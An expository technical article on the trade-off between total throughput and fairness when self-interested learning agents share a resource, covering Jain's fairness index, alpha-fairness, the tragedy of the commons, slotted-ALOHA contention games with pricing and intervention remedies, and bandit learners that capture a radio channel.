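# Throughput and fairness when self-interested learners share a resource

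## What is being traded off, and how it is measured

Self-interested learners share a resource when several agents draw on the same limited capacity, each adjusts its behaviour by trial and error, and each gains only from what it obtains for itself. The resource may be a radio channel, an Internet link, a group of servers, a fishery or a stretch of road, and the agents may be people, firms or computer programs. Engineers, economists and computer scientists ask how much the resource yields in total and how evenly the agents divide it. The total yield is usually called throughput, a networking term for the useful output of the resource per unit of time, summed over all agents.

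Selfish use can go wrong in two ways. In capture, one or a few agents hold the resource nearly all the time. Total throughput may stay high, but the other agents suffer starvation, meaning they get little or nothing for a long period. In overuse, the agents together demand so much that total throughput falls, through collisions, overload or the exhaustion of a stock.

### Two people on one access point

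Suppose two people share a Wi-Fi access point. One sits beside it and transmits at 11 Mbit/s, while the other sits at the far end of the building, where a weak signal limits the radio to 1 Mbit/s. *Time-based Fairness Improves Performance in Multi-rate WLANs* (Tan and Guttag, 2004) measured this arrangement with two computers uploading files. The computers uploaded a combined 5.08 Mbit/s of useful data when both transmitted at 11 Mbit/s, and 0.78 Mbit/s when both transmitted at 1 Mbit/s. With one at each rate, the total was 1.34 Mbit/s, or about 0.67 for each person, which is less than half the 2.93 one might expect from averaging the other two totals.

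The cause is the access rule of the Wi-Fi standard then in use, which gives every station an equal chance to send the next packet, however long that packet takes. A slow packet takes several times as long as a fast one, so the distant computer occupied the channel 6.4 times as long as its neighbour. Heusse, Rousseau and colleagues derived the general result in *Performance anomaly of 802.11b*. Over a cycle, each station sends one packet, so all of them get the same rate, and the slowest radio largely determines that rate. In one of their tests, a computer's rate fell from 3.36 to 0.76 Mbit/s when its only neighbour dropped to the lowest speed.

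Tan and Guttag proposed giving each person equal airtime instead of equal turns, which give each person equal data. Each person then gets the rate they would have if the other person's radio were the same speed as theirs, which is 2.54 Mbit/s for the near person and 0.39 Mbit/s for the far one. Compared with equal turns, the total more than doubles, but the far person loses about two fifths of their rate. Tan and Guttag explicitly declined to call either rule fairer.

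### Agents that choose for themselves

In the Wi-Fi example, a fixed protocol determines which station transmits. Stations could instead choose how often to transmit and learn from experience which choice works best for them. An independent learner is an agent that adjusts its behaviour based on its own observations and reward, treating the other agents as part of its environment. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes independent learners trained in a simulated harvesting game with an algorithm designed for a single agent. Because the other agents are also learning, a choice that worked earlier may stop working when they change their behaviour, and the mathematical assumptions behind the single-agent algorithm no longer hold.

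Much also depends on what the designer rewards. An agent with a local reward gains only from its own success, while one with a global reward gains from any agent's success. A global reward therefore gives an agent a reason to hold back when another can make better use of the resource, but the agent may struggle to tell how much its own actions contributed.

Self-interested agents might settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. This outcome is not necessarily good for the group. The price of anarchy measures how bad it can be by dividing the best achievable total welfare by the total welfare at the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium achieves the best possible total, and a value of 3 means that the best achievable total is three times as large.

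Learners may not reach a Nash equilibrium, and theorists often make the weaker assumption that they are no-regret learners. A no-regret learner's average reward approaches that of the best single fixed action in hindsight. For example, a station that has chosen among ten transmission rates for a million rounds has no regret if using any one of those rates throughout would have earned it hardly more per round, given what the other stations did. The guarantee applies only to the learner's own reward.

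When selfish behaviour leads to a bad outcome, a designer can change the rules. A mechanism is a rule that turns agents' actions or reports into allocations and payments, chosen so that selfish behaviour leads to a wanted outcome. Johari and Tsitsiklis, in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, study a simple mechanism for sharing a network link, in which each user submits a bid and receives a fraction of the link equal to their bid divided by the sum of all bids. In other mechanisms, agents report what they want. Such a mechanism is strategy-proof if no agent gains by misreporting.

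### Jain's index

To say that one outcome is more equal than another, researchers need a number, and most of the networking literature takes the one that Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, proposed at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. For n agents with shares x₁ to xₙ, Jain's index is

J = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)² / [n · (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)]

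The index equals 1 when all shares are equal and 1/n when one agent has everything. The paper's example is 20 dollars divided among 100 people. If everyone receives 20 cents, the index is 1. If ten people receive two dollars each and the rest nothing, it is 0.10, and if twenty people receive one dollar each, it is 0.20. When k of n agents split the resource equally and the others get nothing, the index is k/n, so it can easily be read as the fraction of agents who do well.

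Jain, Chiu and Hawe preferred this formula to the variance because the variance changes with the unit of measurement. Counting in pennies instead of dollars, for example, multiplies it by 10,000. They also rejected the ratio of the smallest share to the largest because it depends only on those two shares. Their index equals 1/(1 + c²), where c is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the shares divided by their mean.

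Because the lower limit is 1/n, scores are hard to compare between groups of different sizes. A score of 0.5 is the worst possible with two agents, since one of them gets nothing, but with a hundred agents it could mean that fifty share everything equally and the other fifty get nothing.

Anyone using the formula must also choose what x stands for, which was deliberately left open. The suggested options are throughput, response time, or the fraction of each user's demand that the system meets. In the Wi-Fi example, equal turns score 1 if x is data and badly if x is airtime, and equal airtime does the opposite. The formula can also handle unequal entitlements. If one of two customers pays twice as much as the other and gets two thirds of the resource, dividing that customer's allocation by two before applying the formula gives a score of 1.

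### From the largest total to equal shares

Jain's index grades an allocation after the fact. To choose one, a designer needs an objective, and the standard family is alpha-fairness, which Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, introduced to networking as a generalisation of two older rules. The designer picks the feasible allocation that maximises the sum over all agents of U(x), where

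U(x) = x^(1−α) / (1−α) for α ≠ 1, and U(x) = ln x for α = 1.

*On the Aloha throughput-fairness tradeoff* (2016) points out that economists had long used nearly the same function, called isoelastic utility. The parameter α sets how quickly extra amounts lose value as an agent's share grows. A small gain for an agent with share x counts in proportion to 1/x^α. At α = 0 every unit counts the same whoever receives it, so the rule maximises the total. At α = 1 a unit given to an agent with a tenth of another's share counts ten times as much, and at α = 2 it counts a hundred times as much. As α grows without limit, only the worst-off agent matters. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to the long-run rewards of learning agents, so an agent's gains count for less in training when its rewards are already high.

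Max-min fairness, the limit of the family as α grows, makes the worst-off agent's share as large as possible, then the next worst-off agent's, and so on. Proportional fairness, at α = 1, maximises the sum of the logarithms of the shares. Mo and Walrand take an equivalent definition from the mathematician Frank Kelly, in which an allocation is proportionally fair if no move to another feasible allocation produces total percentage gains larger than the total percentage losses.

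A simplified version of the Wi-Fi example shows what these rules do. Two links run at 10 and 1 Mbit/s when each has the channel to itself, and there are no overheads. If the fast user has a fraction t of the airtime, it gets 10t Mbit/s and the slow user gets 1 − t Mbit/s.

Total throughput is largest at t = 1, where the faster user gets 10 Mbit/s and the other gets nothing. Proportional fairness maximises ln(10t) + ln(1 − t). The factor of 10 only adds a constant, so the maximum is at t = 1/2, which gives the users equal airtime and rates of 5 and 0.5 Mbit/s. Max-min fairness requires 10t = 1 − t, so t = 1/11 and each user gets about 0.91 Mbit/s. For values of α in between, each user's airtime is proportional to their link speed raised to the power (1 − α)/α.

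| Rule | Fast user (Mbit/s) | Slow user (Mbit/s) | Total (Mbit/s) | Jain's index | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum total (α = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 0% |
| α = 0.5 | 9.09 | 0.09 | 9.18 | 0.51 | 8% |
| Proportional fairness (α = 1) | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.60 | 45% |
| α = 2 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.16 | 0.79 | 68% |
| Max-min fairness (α → ∞) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 1.00 | 82% |

The last column shows the price of fairness, which Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) define as the share of the maximum total that a group gives up to satisfy a fairness rule. Here the group loses 4.5 of 10 Mbit/s under proportional fairness and 8.2 under max-min fairness. These losses are large because the two links differ so much in speed. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis proved that if every agent could reach the same maximum when served alone, and the feasible allocations form a convex set,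 two agents never lose more than about 9% of the total under proportional fairness or 11% under max-min fairness. The guarantees weaken as the number of agents rises.

Mo and Walrand observe that when all users share a single link of fixed capacity and turn it into data equally well, every rule with α above zero gives an equal split, which does not reduce total throughput. The rules give different allocations when some agents use more of the resource per unit of output than others. For instance, a connection that crosses two busy links takes capacity from the users of both. If each link has capacity 1 and one other user, the largest total is 2, with nothing for the long connection. Proportional fairness gives that connection 1/3, for a total of 5/3, and max-min fairness gives everyone 1/2, for a total of 3/2.

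One argument for treating α = 1 as the correct compromise is that it maximises the sum of the logarithms of the shares, which is the same as maximising their product. John Nash derived this solution in 1950 from a set of axioms about bargaining. (The Nash bargaining solution is different from a Nash equilibrium.) *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* is more cautious about treating α = 1 as correct.

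As that 2020 paper notes, the derivation rests on a strong axiom that rules out comparing one party's utility with another's. Bargaining theories also assume that each party has a fallback if talks fail. If the slow user in the example has a decent mobile connection to fall back on, the bargaining argument no longer supports an even split of the airtime.

### The tragedy of the commons

In the airtime example, the channel delivers some throughput under every rule, and the argument is over who gets it. Economists studying natural resources worried about a different failure, which H. Scott Gordon (1954) analysed in a fishery open to anyone with a boat. Each new boat lowers the catch of all the others, but its owner considers only the average catch. Boats therefore keep arriving until that average barely covers the cost of going out, and the surplus the fishery could have produced is lost.

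Garrett Hardin (1968) gave the argument its best-known form and its name, the tragedy of the commons. A herdsman who adds an animal to a common pasture keeps all the proceeds from it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. Each therefore keeps adding animals, and the pasture fails. Lutu (2010) applied Hardin's analysis to an engineered system, the Internet's global routing table, a shared resource that networks inflate when they split their address blocks for their own benefit.

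A small game makes the loss exact. Each of n agents chooses an amount xᵢ to take from a common resource, and the value of every unit falls as total use X = x₁ + … + xₙ rises, so that agent i earns

xᵢ (1 − X).

An agent that treats the others' use as fixed earns the most when the gain from one more unit, 1 − X, equals the resulting loss on the units it already takes, xᵢ. Since xᵢ = 1 − X for every agent, all n agents take the same amount x, and solving x = 1 − nx gives x = 1/(n + 1). Each agent then earns 1/(n + 1)², for a total of n/(n + 1)².

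A planner would instead choose a total use of X = 1/2, which maximises X(1 − X) and gives joint earnings of 1/4. The price of anarchy is therefore (n + 1)²/(4n). A lone agent loses nothing, since it bears all the damage it causes. Two agents earn 2/9, or 89% of the possible total. Ten earn about a third of that total, and a hundred earn 4%. The surplus approaches zero as n grows, which is Gordon's result for the open fishery.

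The political scientist Elinor Ostrom objected to applying this logic to real commons. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she documented Swiss alpine pastures, Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation systems that their users had managed for centuries, with rules about who may take what, monitoring by the users themselves, and penalties that start small. Perolat and colleagues likewise contrast the theory's pessimistic prediction with evidence that communities frequently organise themselves to solve the problem. Ostrom disputed the assumption that people in a commons can only choose how much to take, when in practice they can also talk, watch one another and change the rules. Her objection does not affect the mathematics of the game. Hardin later conceded that he should have written of an unmanaged commons. Independent learners that are trained on a local reward and have no way to make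 agreements are much closer to Hardin's herdsmen than most villagers are.

### Why only capture is a trade-off

Anyone assessing a shared resource needs both the total and Jain's index, because either can be at its maximum when the outcome is bad by the other measure. In the commons game, everyone takes and earns the same amount, so Jain's index is 1 for any number of agents, even when there are a hundred and they have destroyed 96% of the value. In the airtime example, the total can be at its maximum of 10 Mbit/s while the fast user holds the channel all the time.

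As long as the two Wi-Fi users fill all the airtime, neither can gain throughput unless the other loses some, and each additional 1 Mbit/s for the slow user takes 10 Mbit/s from the fast one. This is a strict trade-off between throughput and fairness, and someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

Overuse requires no such decision. Ten agents at the equilibrium of the commons game each take 1/11 and earn about 0.008. If all of them cut back to 0.05, each earns 0.025, three times as much, and the division stays equal, so every agent prefers this arrangement. But it does not hold by itself. If the other nine keep taking 0.05, an agent that raises its own take to 0.275 triples its earnings again, to about 0.076. A remedy for overuse has to remove that incentive.

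Both failures can still occur in one system, and fixing overuse can produce capture. If a single owner gets the whole commons, that owner takes 1/2 and earns 1/4, the maximum possible. Perolat and colleagues explain that an owner who alone will profit from future yields has an incentive to protect them. Throughput recovers completely, but Jain's index drops from 1 to 1/n.

### What an equal score can hide

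Even when reported alongside total throughput, Jain's index leaves out things that users care about, such as need. A rate of 0.5 Mbit/s may be useless for a video call but adequate for an overnight backup. Jain, Chiu and Hawe partly address this by suggesting that the index score the fraction of demand each user receives. *A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations* (2017) objects that the index then always favours proportional division, even when another division would suit the allocation problem better. The method also requires knowing users' demands, and a self-interested agent that expects to receive a fraction of what it asks for has an incentive to ask for more.

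The index also does not measure harm to others. Two senders can have equal rates even if one fills the queue and delays the other's packets. Some network researchers therefore prefer to measure how much a newcomer worsens the performance of existing senders.

Measured fairness also depends on the period of measurement. Two users who alternate every second and two who alternate every month both score 1 over a year, but each user in the monthly pair goes without access for a month at a time. Wi-Fi's access rule shares access evenly over long periods but unevenly over short ones, as Heusse and colleagues acknowledge.

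*Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) shows that a cumulative fairness score can hide a failure to take turns. In the experiment, between two and ten independent learners raced repeatedly for a prize that only one could win outright. Papadopoulos and colleagues scored fairness as total reward divided by n times the top earner's reward, where n is the number of agents, a simpler measure than Jain's. With three or more agents the learners scored above 0.92, which looks close to ideal. Papadopoulos and colleagues then examined short runs of n rounds, in which orderly turn-taking would give each agent exactly one win. On their main measure of turn-taking, the learners did 7 to 35% worse than agents moving at random. The cumulative score revealed the problem only with two agents, where one of them monopolised the prize. The experiment used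 a deliberately simple learning algorithm, and a better one might well take turns, but its cumulative score would be about as high.

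## Selfish transmitters on one radio channel: the game

A radio channel is also a resource that only one agent can use at a time. If two agents transmit at once, their signals interfere and usually neither packet arrives. The simplest protocol for sharing a channel is slotted ALOHA, which dates from the early 1970s. It divides time into slots, each long enough for one packet. In every slot each agent either sends or waits, and a packet gets through only if nobody else sends in that slot. According to MacKenzie and Wicker's *Stability of Multipacket Slotted Aloha with Selfish Users and Perfect Information*, almost all cellular systems of the early 2000s used ALOHA when a phone requested access to the network.

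### The best equal rate

Suppose n agents always have a packet waiting, and each sends in any given slot with probability p, independently of the others. An agent succeeds when it sends and the other n − 1 stay silent, which has probability p(1 − p)^(n−1). Throughput in packets per slot is the sum over all agents:

T = n p (1 − p)^(n−1)

The derivative with respect to p is n(1 − p)^(n−2)(1 − np), which is positive below p = 1/n and negative above it. The best equal probability is therefore 1/n, at which the group makes one attempt per slot on average, and throughput is

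T = (1 − 1/n)^(n−1)

The maximum throughput is 0.5 packets per slot for two agents, 0.387 for ten and 0.370 for a hundred, and it approaches 1/e, about 0.368, as n grows. In a large group at this optimum, about 37% of slots deliver a packet, another 37% stay empty and 26% contain a collision. *Unsourced Random Access* (2025) gets the same limit from a model in which packets arrive at random from an unlimited population. With λ packets per slot on average, throughput is λe^(−λ), which peaks at λ = 1.

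The 1/e limit holds only for agents that send independently and at equal rates. Two agents that take turns get half the slots each, but if they each send at random half the time, they get only a quarter each. One agent can also fill every slot by sending constantly while the others stay silent. *KISS* (2026), which studies stations that learn when to transmit, takes 1/e as the best throughput its distributed agents can reach.

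No agent has a reason to keep sending with probability 1/n. With 20 agents at p = 0.05, each delivers a packet in 1.9% of slots, for a total throughput of 0.377. If one of them starts sending in every slot, its packets arrive whenever the other 19 are silent, which is 37.7% of the time. That agent has captured the channel. It now has 20 times its former throughput and the others have none, but the total is unchanged. If a second agent does the same, the channel is overused, every slot contains a collision, and the total falls to zero.

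### The contention game

Park and van der Schaar (2008), in *Stackelberg Contention Games in Multiuser Networks*, turned this situation into a formal game. Each agent i picks a sending probability pᵢ between 0 and 1 and keeps it for the whole session. Sending costs nothing, and the agent's payoff is

uᵢ = kᵢ pᵢ sᵢ

where kᵢ > 0 is the value it places on a delivered packet and sᵢ is the probability that all the other agents are silent, the product of (1 − pⱼ) over every j other than i.

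Their Proposition 1 states that a set of sending probabilities is a Nash equilibrium if and only if at least one agent has pᵢ = 1. The proof starts from agent i's best reply. If some other agent always sends, then sᵢ = 0 and agent i gets nothing whatever it does, so every pᵢ is a best reply. If no other agent always sends, then sᵢ > 0 and agent i's payoff rises linearly with pᵢ, so the only best reply is pᵢ = 1.

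Suppose one agent always sends. This is a best reply, because pᵢ = 1 is a best reply in both cases. The other agents all face an agent that always sends, so any sending probability is a best reply for them, and the profile is an equilibrium. If instead every agent sends with a probability below 1, then sᵢ > 0 for each of them. Each would gain by moving to pᵢ = 1, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

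Therefore, no equilibrium is both fair and efficient. If exactly one agent always sends, it gets whatever throughput there is and the others get none, and if two or more always send, nobody gets any. Only n equilibrium outcomes are efficient, meaning that no agent could do better without another doing worse, and in each of them one agent has the channel entirely to itself. Since welfare at the worst equilibrium is zero, the price of anarchy is infinite.

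Park and van der Schaar consider the most likely equilibrium to be total collapse, in which every agent always sends. Always sending is a weakly dominant strategy, meaning that it never does worse than any alternative and sometimes does better. An agent can also adopt it without knowing anything about the others, whereas the capture equilibria require the agents to settle on which of them gets the channel.

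This prediction depends heavily on the assumption that transmitting carries no penalty. An agent shut out by a constant sender gains nothing by transmitting and continues only because it loses nothing either. Even a small penalty for battery use would make it stop. MacKenzie and Wicker (2001) had already found, in *Game theory and the design of self-configuring, adaptive wireless networks*, that rational selfish users in a simplified ALOHA system do not always transmit, a result they called surprising.

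### Adding a cost for collisions

The effect of such a penalty is easiest to see when a delivered packet is worth +1, waiting 0 and a collision −1. This part derives its results here rather than taking them from a paper.

Let s again be the probability that all the others are silent. Sending earns s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1 on average and waiting earns 0, so an agent should send if s is above 1/2 and wait if s is below 1/2. At 1/2, it is indifferent.

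Suppose one agent always sends and the rest never do. The sender earns 1 per slot and would earn less by sending less often. Each silent agent earns 0 and would earn −1 in any slot where it sent. Every agent would therefore lose by changing its behaviour, so this is a strict equilibrium. Without the collision penalty, the silent agents were indifferent between sending and waiting. The penalty also means that total collapse is no longer an equilibrium, because each agent then earns −1 and would do better by waiting.

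There is also an equilibrium in which all agents send with the same probability. They must be indifferent between sending and waiting, so the others' silence must have probability 1/2:

(1 − p)^(n−1) = 1/2, which gives p = 1 − 2^(−1/(n−1))

For n = 20, p is about 0.036 and throughput is 20 × 0.036 × 1/2, or about 0.36. That is 95% of 0.377, the highest throughput possible when all transmitters use the same probability. Jain's index is 1.

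This equilibrium is not strict, because an agent earns the same from sending as from waiting when the others play the mix. It is also unstable. If one agent starts sending more often, the others find the channel busy more than half the time and do better by waiting, which makes sending more attractive to the first. If the agents instead take turns choosing their best reply, capture occurs within a single round, because the first agent to find s above 1/2 sends constantly and every agent after it goes silent. How learning algorithms behave in this game depends on how they update.

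The other weakness is that every agent's average payoff is zero, as in Gordon's open fishery, because the losses from collisions cancel the gains from delivered packets. If all 20 agents halved their sending probability, throughput would fall to about 0.25, but each agent's average payoff would be positive.

There are also intermediate equilibria, in which any m of the n agents each transmit with probability p, where (1 − p)^(m−1) = 1/2, and the rest stay silent. A silent agent finds the channel free less than half the time, so it prefers to wait. Jain's index in such an equilibrium is m/n.

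A collision cost of 1 is somewhat too high for a large group. With a general cost d, sending earns s − (1 − s)d, so agents are indifferent when s = d/(1 + d). As n grows, the probability that the others are silent approaches e^(−G), where G = np is the average number of attempts per slot. Throughput approaches Gs, and since G = −ln s,

T = −s ln s

The maximum is at s = 1/e. Setting d/(1 + d) = 1/e gives d = 1/(e − 1), or about 0.58. At this value of d, the symmetric equilibrium reaches the maximum value of 1/e.

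| Collision cost d | Others silent (s) | Attempts per slot (G) | Throughput, large n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.40 | 0.22 |
| 0.58 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

Throughput approaches zero as the cost approaches zero. The best cost depends on group size, and is exactly 1 for two agents and 0.61 for twenty.

### MacKenzie and Wicker's result

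In MacKenzie and Wicker's *Stability* paper, each transmission subtracts c from the agent's payoff, so a success yields 1 − c, a failure yields −c, and waiting yields 0. Agents join when they have a packet, leave once they have delivered it, and always know how many others are waiting. MacKenzie and Wicker proved that the selfish system stays stable on an ordinary collision channel as long as fewer than −c ln c packets arrive per slot. At c = 1/e the limit is 1/e, the same as under central control.

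The two results agree. Dividing all payoffs in the game that uses c by 1 − c leaves each agent's preferences unchanged and makes a success worth 1 and a failure worth −c/(1 − c). The collision cost is then d = c/(1 − c), so c = 1/e corresponds to d = 1/(e − 1).

MacKenzie and Wicker's result is often cited as showing that selfishness need not hurt throughput, for example in *Aloha Games with Spatial Reuse* (Lyu, Chew and Wong, 2013). But it rests on two assumptions that exclude capture. MacKenzie and Wicker consider only equilibria in which all agents use the same strategy, because they treat ALOHA users as indistinguishable, and each agent leaves after one delivery, so none can hold the channel for long. When the same agents always have more to send, capture equilibria are possible again. *CSMA Local Area Networking under Dynamic Altruism* (Antoniadis, Fdida and colleagues, 2012) compares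 the two-player version to the game of chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve. The two-player version has two equilibria where one player transmits and the other waits, and one where both choose at random between transmitting and waiting. *Static and Repeated Cooperative Games for the Optimization of the AoI* (2025) finds the same kinds of equilibria between two devices that try to keep their information fresh but incur a penalty for transmitting.

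*A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks* (2015) gives a more general account of how selfish agents behave in this game. The contention game with a cost per attempt has a potential, which is a function that changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever only that agent changes its strategy. Apart from a constant, this function is the probability that the channel is busy minus the total cost of all attempts. Agents that improve their own payoffs one at a time therefore increase the share of busy slots, net of costs, and busy slots include those with collisions.

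The cost c would also have the right value only by luck. MacKenzie and Wicker point out that it reflects battery life and transmitter power relative to the value of a packet, so a network designer cannot set it directly. Researchers have proposed that designers instead change the incentives by charging for attempts or by interfering with transmissions to punish excessive attempts.

### Pricing

*Pricing and Intervention in Slotted-Aloha* (Canzian, Xiao and colleagues, 2012) analyses both. In its model, agent i values its throughput at θᵢ times the logarithm of that throughput, where θᵢ measures how much the agent cares about throughput, and the designer wants to maximise the total value across agents. With equal θ this is the proportional fairness objective, which rules out capture because an agent with zero throughput would make the total minus infinity. The total is highest when each agent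 i sends with probability θᵢ divided by the sum of all the θs, which is 1/n for n agents with equal θ.

Under pricing, the designer announces a price per unit of sending probability, a device estimates how often each agent sends, and each agent pays the price times that estimate. An agent's choice of pᵢ affects its own utility only through θᵢ ln pᵢ minus the payment, and this difference is greatest at pᵢ = θᵢ/price. The designer sets the price equal to the sum of the θs, so every agent picks the optimal probability. These choices are the game's only equilibrium. With 20 identical agents and θ = 1, the price is 20 and each agent chooses 0.05.

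The outcome depends on what the price applies to. Kesidis and Jin (2012), in *Stochastic Loss Aversion for Random Medium Access*, study a price on delivered packets, so collisions are free. Each agent wants a certain throughput at that price and adjusts its sending probability to get it. In their example, two agents want 8/15 and 1/15 of the slots. They can get this by sending with probabilities 2/3 and 1/5, and this equilibrium is stable. But if both start by sending much more often, each responds to the other's interference by sending even more until both transmit constantly and deliver nothing. This deadlock is also stable, and a large range of starting points leads to it. Lyu and colleagues proved that when the targets are feasible, agents reach the equilibrium with the lowest sending probabilities if they start with probabilities no higher than their target rates.

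### Intervention

Park and van der Schaar proposed a remedy that needs no money. A network manager joins the channel as an extra user with no packets of its own. It first chooses a target probability tᵢ for each agent and announces how it will respond to deviations. The agents then choose their sending probabilities, the manager observes them, and for the rest of the session it transmits with probability

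g = (p₁ − t₁)/t₁ + … + (pₙ − tₙ)/tₙ

cut off at 0 and 1. The manager's transmissions collide with everyone else's, so a higher g lowers every agent's throughput.

Suppose 20 agents each have a target of 0.05. If one raises its transmission probability to 0.06, it exceeds its target by 20%, so the manager transmits in 20% of slots. The agent's chance of success is then proportional to 0.06 × 0.8 = 0.048, down from 0.05. At 0.10, the manager transmits in every slot and nothing gets through. An agent that transmits less often than its target also loses throughput, because the manager is already silent and cannot transmit any less in response. If the others keep to their targets, each agent does best by keeping to its own, and the manager never has to transmit.

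The manager can choose any targets strictly between 0 and 1, so it also decides how to trade total value against equality. Park and van der Schaar calculated this for ten agents that value a packet at 1, 2, 3, ..., 10. Targets in proportion to value gave a total payoff of 2.80 per slot, equal sending probabilities gave 2.13, and targets that equalised the agents' payoffs gave 1.38. Throughput stayed between 0.39 and 0.40 packets per slot, so the differences in total payoff came almost entirely from whose packets got through.

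The method has a serious gap because it does not eliminate the old equilibria. If all agents send far too often, the manager jams every slot, and no agent can end the punishment by cutting back alone. Park and van der Schaar show that, under certain conditions, the manager can move the agents out of this equilibrium by first tolerating more traffic and then tightening the rule step by step. Capture, in which one agent always sends and the others stay silent, is harder to eliminate. With equal targets of 1/n, the sending agent exceeds its target by a relative amount of n − 1, while each of the n − 1 silent agents falls short by 1. These deviations cancel, so g is zero and the manager does not intervene.

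Canzian and colleagues avoid this problem by punishing agents individually. Their device jams the acknowledgement that tells a sender its packet has arrived, with a probability that depends only on how far that sender exceeds its target. If the penalty rises steeply enough, keeping to the target is a best choice for each agent whatever the others do. In the only other equilibria, at least two agents transmit constantly and no agent gets any throughput.

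### What each remedy needs to observe

Both remedies require estimating how often each agent sends, which is difficult because a receiver cannot easily tell which agents took part in a collision. Park and van der Schaar suggest counting the empty slots and each agent's successes. The ratio of agent i's successes to empty slots equals pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), so the manager can calculate pᵢ from these counts. A manager that can count only empty slots has to give every agent the same target.

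| | Pricing | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Device must estimate | Each agent's sending probability | Each agent's sending probability |
| Designer must know | How throughput and payments affect each agent | How throughput affects each agent |
| Agents must know | Their unit price | The punishment rule and their target |
| Extra infrastructure | Secure payment collection | A device that can jam signals |
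| Cost if all comply and estimates are exact | The payments | None |

With exact estimates, Canzian and colleagues found that pricing and intervention both give the same total throughput as full cooperation. They rank intervention higher because they subtract the payments from welfare. Each agent pays θᵢ at the optimal price, so the welfare gap widens as agents join. But a payment is a transfer, and the gap would disappear if the operator returned the money as a fixed rebate. Canzian and colleagues list having to decide what to do with the revenue as a drawback of pricing. They also favour intervention because agents may find ways to avoid a charge but cannot avoid jamming while they use the channel.

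Canzian and colleagues also compared pricing and intervention with a random error of up to 0.1 in either direction added to each estimated probability. Under pricing, the errors mostly average out, since an agent that pays too much in one session pays too little in another, but under intervention they trigger punishment of agents that have done nothing wrong. Intervention still performed better as long as the agents did not know about the errors.

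If the agents do know, the device can use a harsher rule, jamming every acknowledgement once an estimate passes a threshold set 0.1 above the target. Agents then stay 0.1 below the threshold to be safe, which puts them exactly on target. This achieves the optimum with up to five agents. With more, the target becomes too small relative to the error. Under the rule that Canzian and colleagues examined, each agent then sends with probability 0.2, regardless of how many others there are. With 15 agents, that gives a throughput of 0.13, compared with 0.38 if they all used the best common probability.

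In their results, fifteen is also the number of agents above which pricing gives higher welfare than intervention. With errors of up to 0.2, intervention gives higher welfare only below nine agents. Both thresholds again come from counting the payments as a loss. With a fixed rebate and errors of up to 0.1, pricing would already give higher welfare at six agents, because each would send with the optimal probability of 1/6 instead of 0.2.

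## Learning transmitters on one radio channel

The contention game with a collision penalty has equilibria in which all agents send equally often and others in which one agent holds the channel. The equilibrium a group of learners reaches depends on how each agent uses its past successes and failures to choose its next action. The simplest learners here are bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among a few actions, estimate the reward from each, and come to prefer those with higher rewards.

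### How one success leads to capture

Zhao and Dai (2025), in *Throughput-Optimal Random Access*, gave each agent one action that transmits and L "null" actions that all do the same thing, which is to wait. The agent keeps a value Q for each action, starting at zero. After taking an action and receiving a reward r, it updates that action's value:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. In each slot the agent takes the action with the highest value and chooses at random among ties. Under the local reward, r is 1 if the agent's own packet gets through and 0 otherwise, so a collision carries no penalty.

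At the start all values are zero, and each agent transmits with probability 1/(L + 1). The null actions exist only to make this probability small. Nothing changes until one agent transmits alone. If α = 0.5, that agent's value for transmitting then rises from 0 to 0.5, while the values of its null actions stay at zero. A second success raises the value for transmitting to 0.75. A collision then halves it to 0.375, and further collisions keep halving it, but it never reaches zero. Transmitting therefore always has a higher value than waiting, so the agent transmits in every slot from then on.

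While it does so, no other agent can succeed. The others earn 0 whether they transmit or wait, so their values all stay at zero and they keep transmitting with probability 1/(L + 1). They are usually silent only because the designer gave them so many ways to wait, not because they learned to be. With 100 agents and 10,000 null actions each, the winner delivers a packet in 99% of slots. With 99 null actions each, collisions would cut that to 37%, and the other agents would still get nothing. In Zhao and Dai's simulations of 100 agents, throughput approached 1 as L grew, while Jain's index stayed at 1/n, or 0.01.

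### Making the winner let go

Zhao and Dai added a threshold to shorten the time the winner keeps the channel. When an agent's value for transmitting falls to the threshold or below, the agent resets that value to zero and goes back to transmitting with probability 1/(L + 1).

If α is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.05, an agent that has held the channel for a while gives it up only after two consecutive collisions. Its value starts close to 1. The first collision reduces it to 0.1, and the second reduces it to 0.01, which triggers the reset. If a packet gets through between the two collisions, the value recovers to 0.91.

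Zhao and Dai found that two is the best number. If a single collision ends the hold, throughput cannot exceed n/(2n − 1), which is about one half. Suppose each waiting agent transmits with a small probability q. A hold lasts about 1/((n − 1)q) slots before one of them interrupts it. All n agents then transmit with probability q, and one succeeds after about 1/(nq) slots. Lowering q lengthens both periods in the same proportion, so the channel is still idle about half the time.

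If a hold ends only after two consecutive collisions, it lasts about 1/((n − 1)q)² slots. As q falls, the hold length grows much faster than the time needed to find the next holder, so throughput can approach 1. Requiring three collisions makes holds longer and sharing less fair without raising the maximum throughput.

### Local and global rewards

Zhao and Dai also tested a global reward, under which every agent receives 1 whenever anyone's packet gets through. They call the two schemes MTOA-L (local) and MTOA-G (global). Under the global reward, the first success raises the winner's value for transmitting and each other agent's value for the null action it had just chosen. Those agents now have a reason to wait, and they never interrupt the winner.

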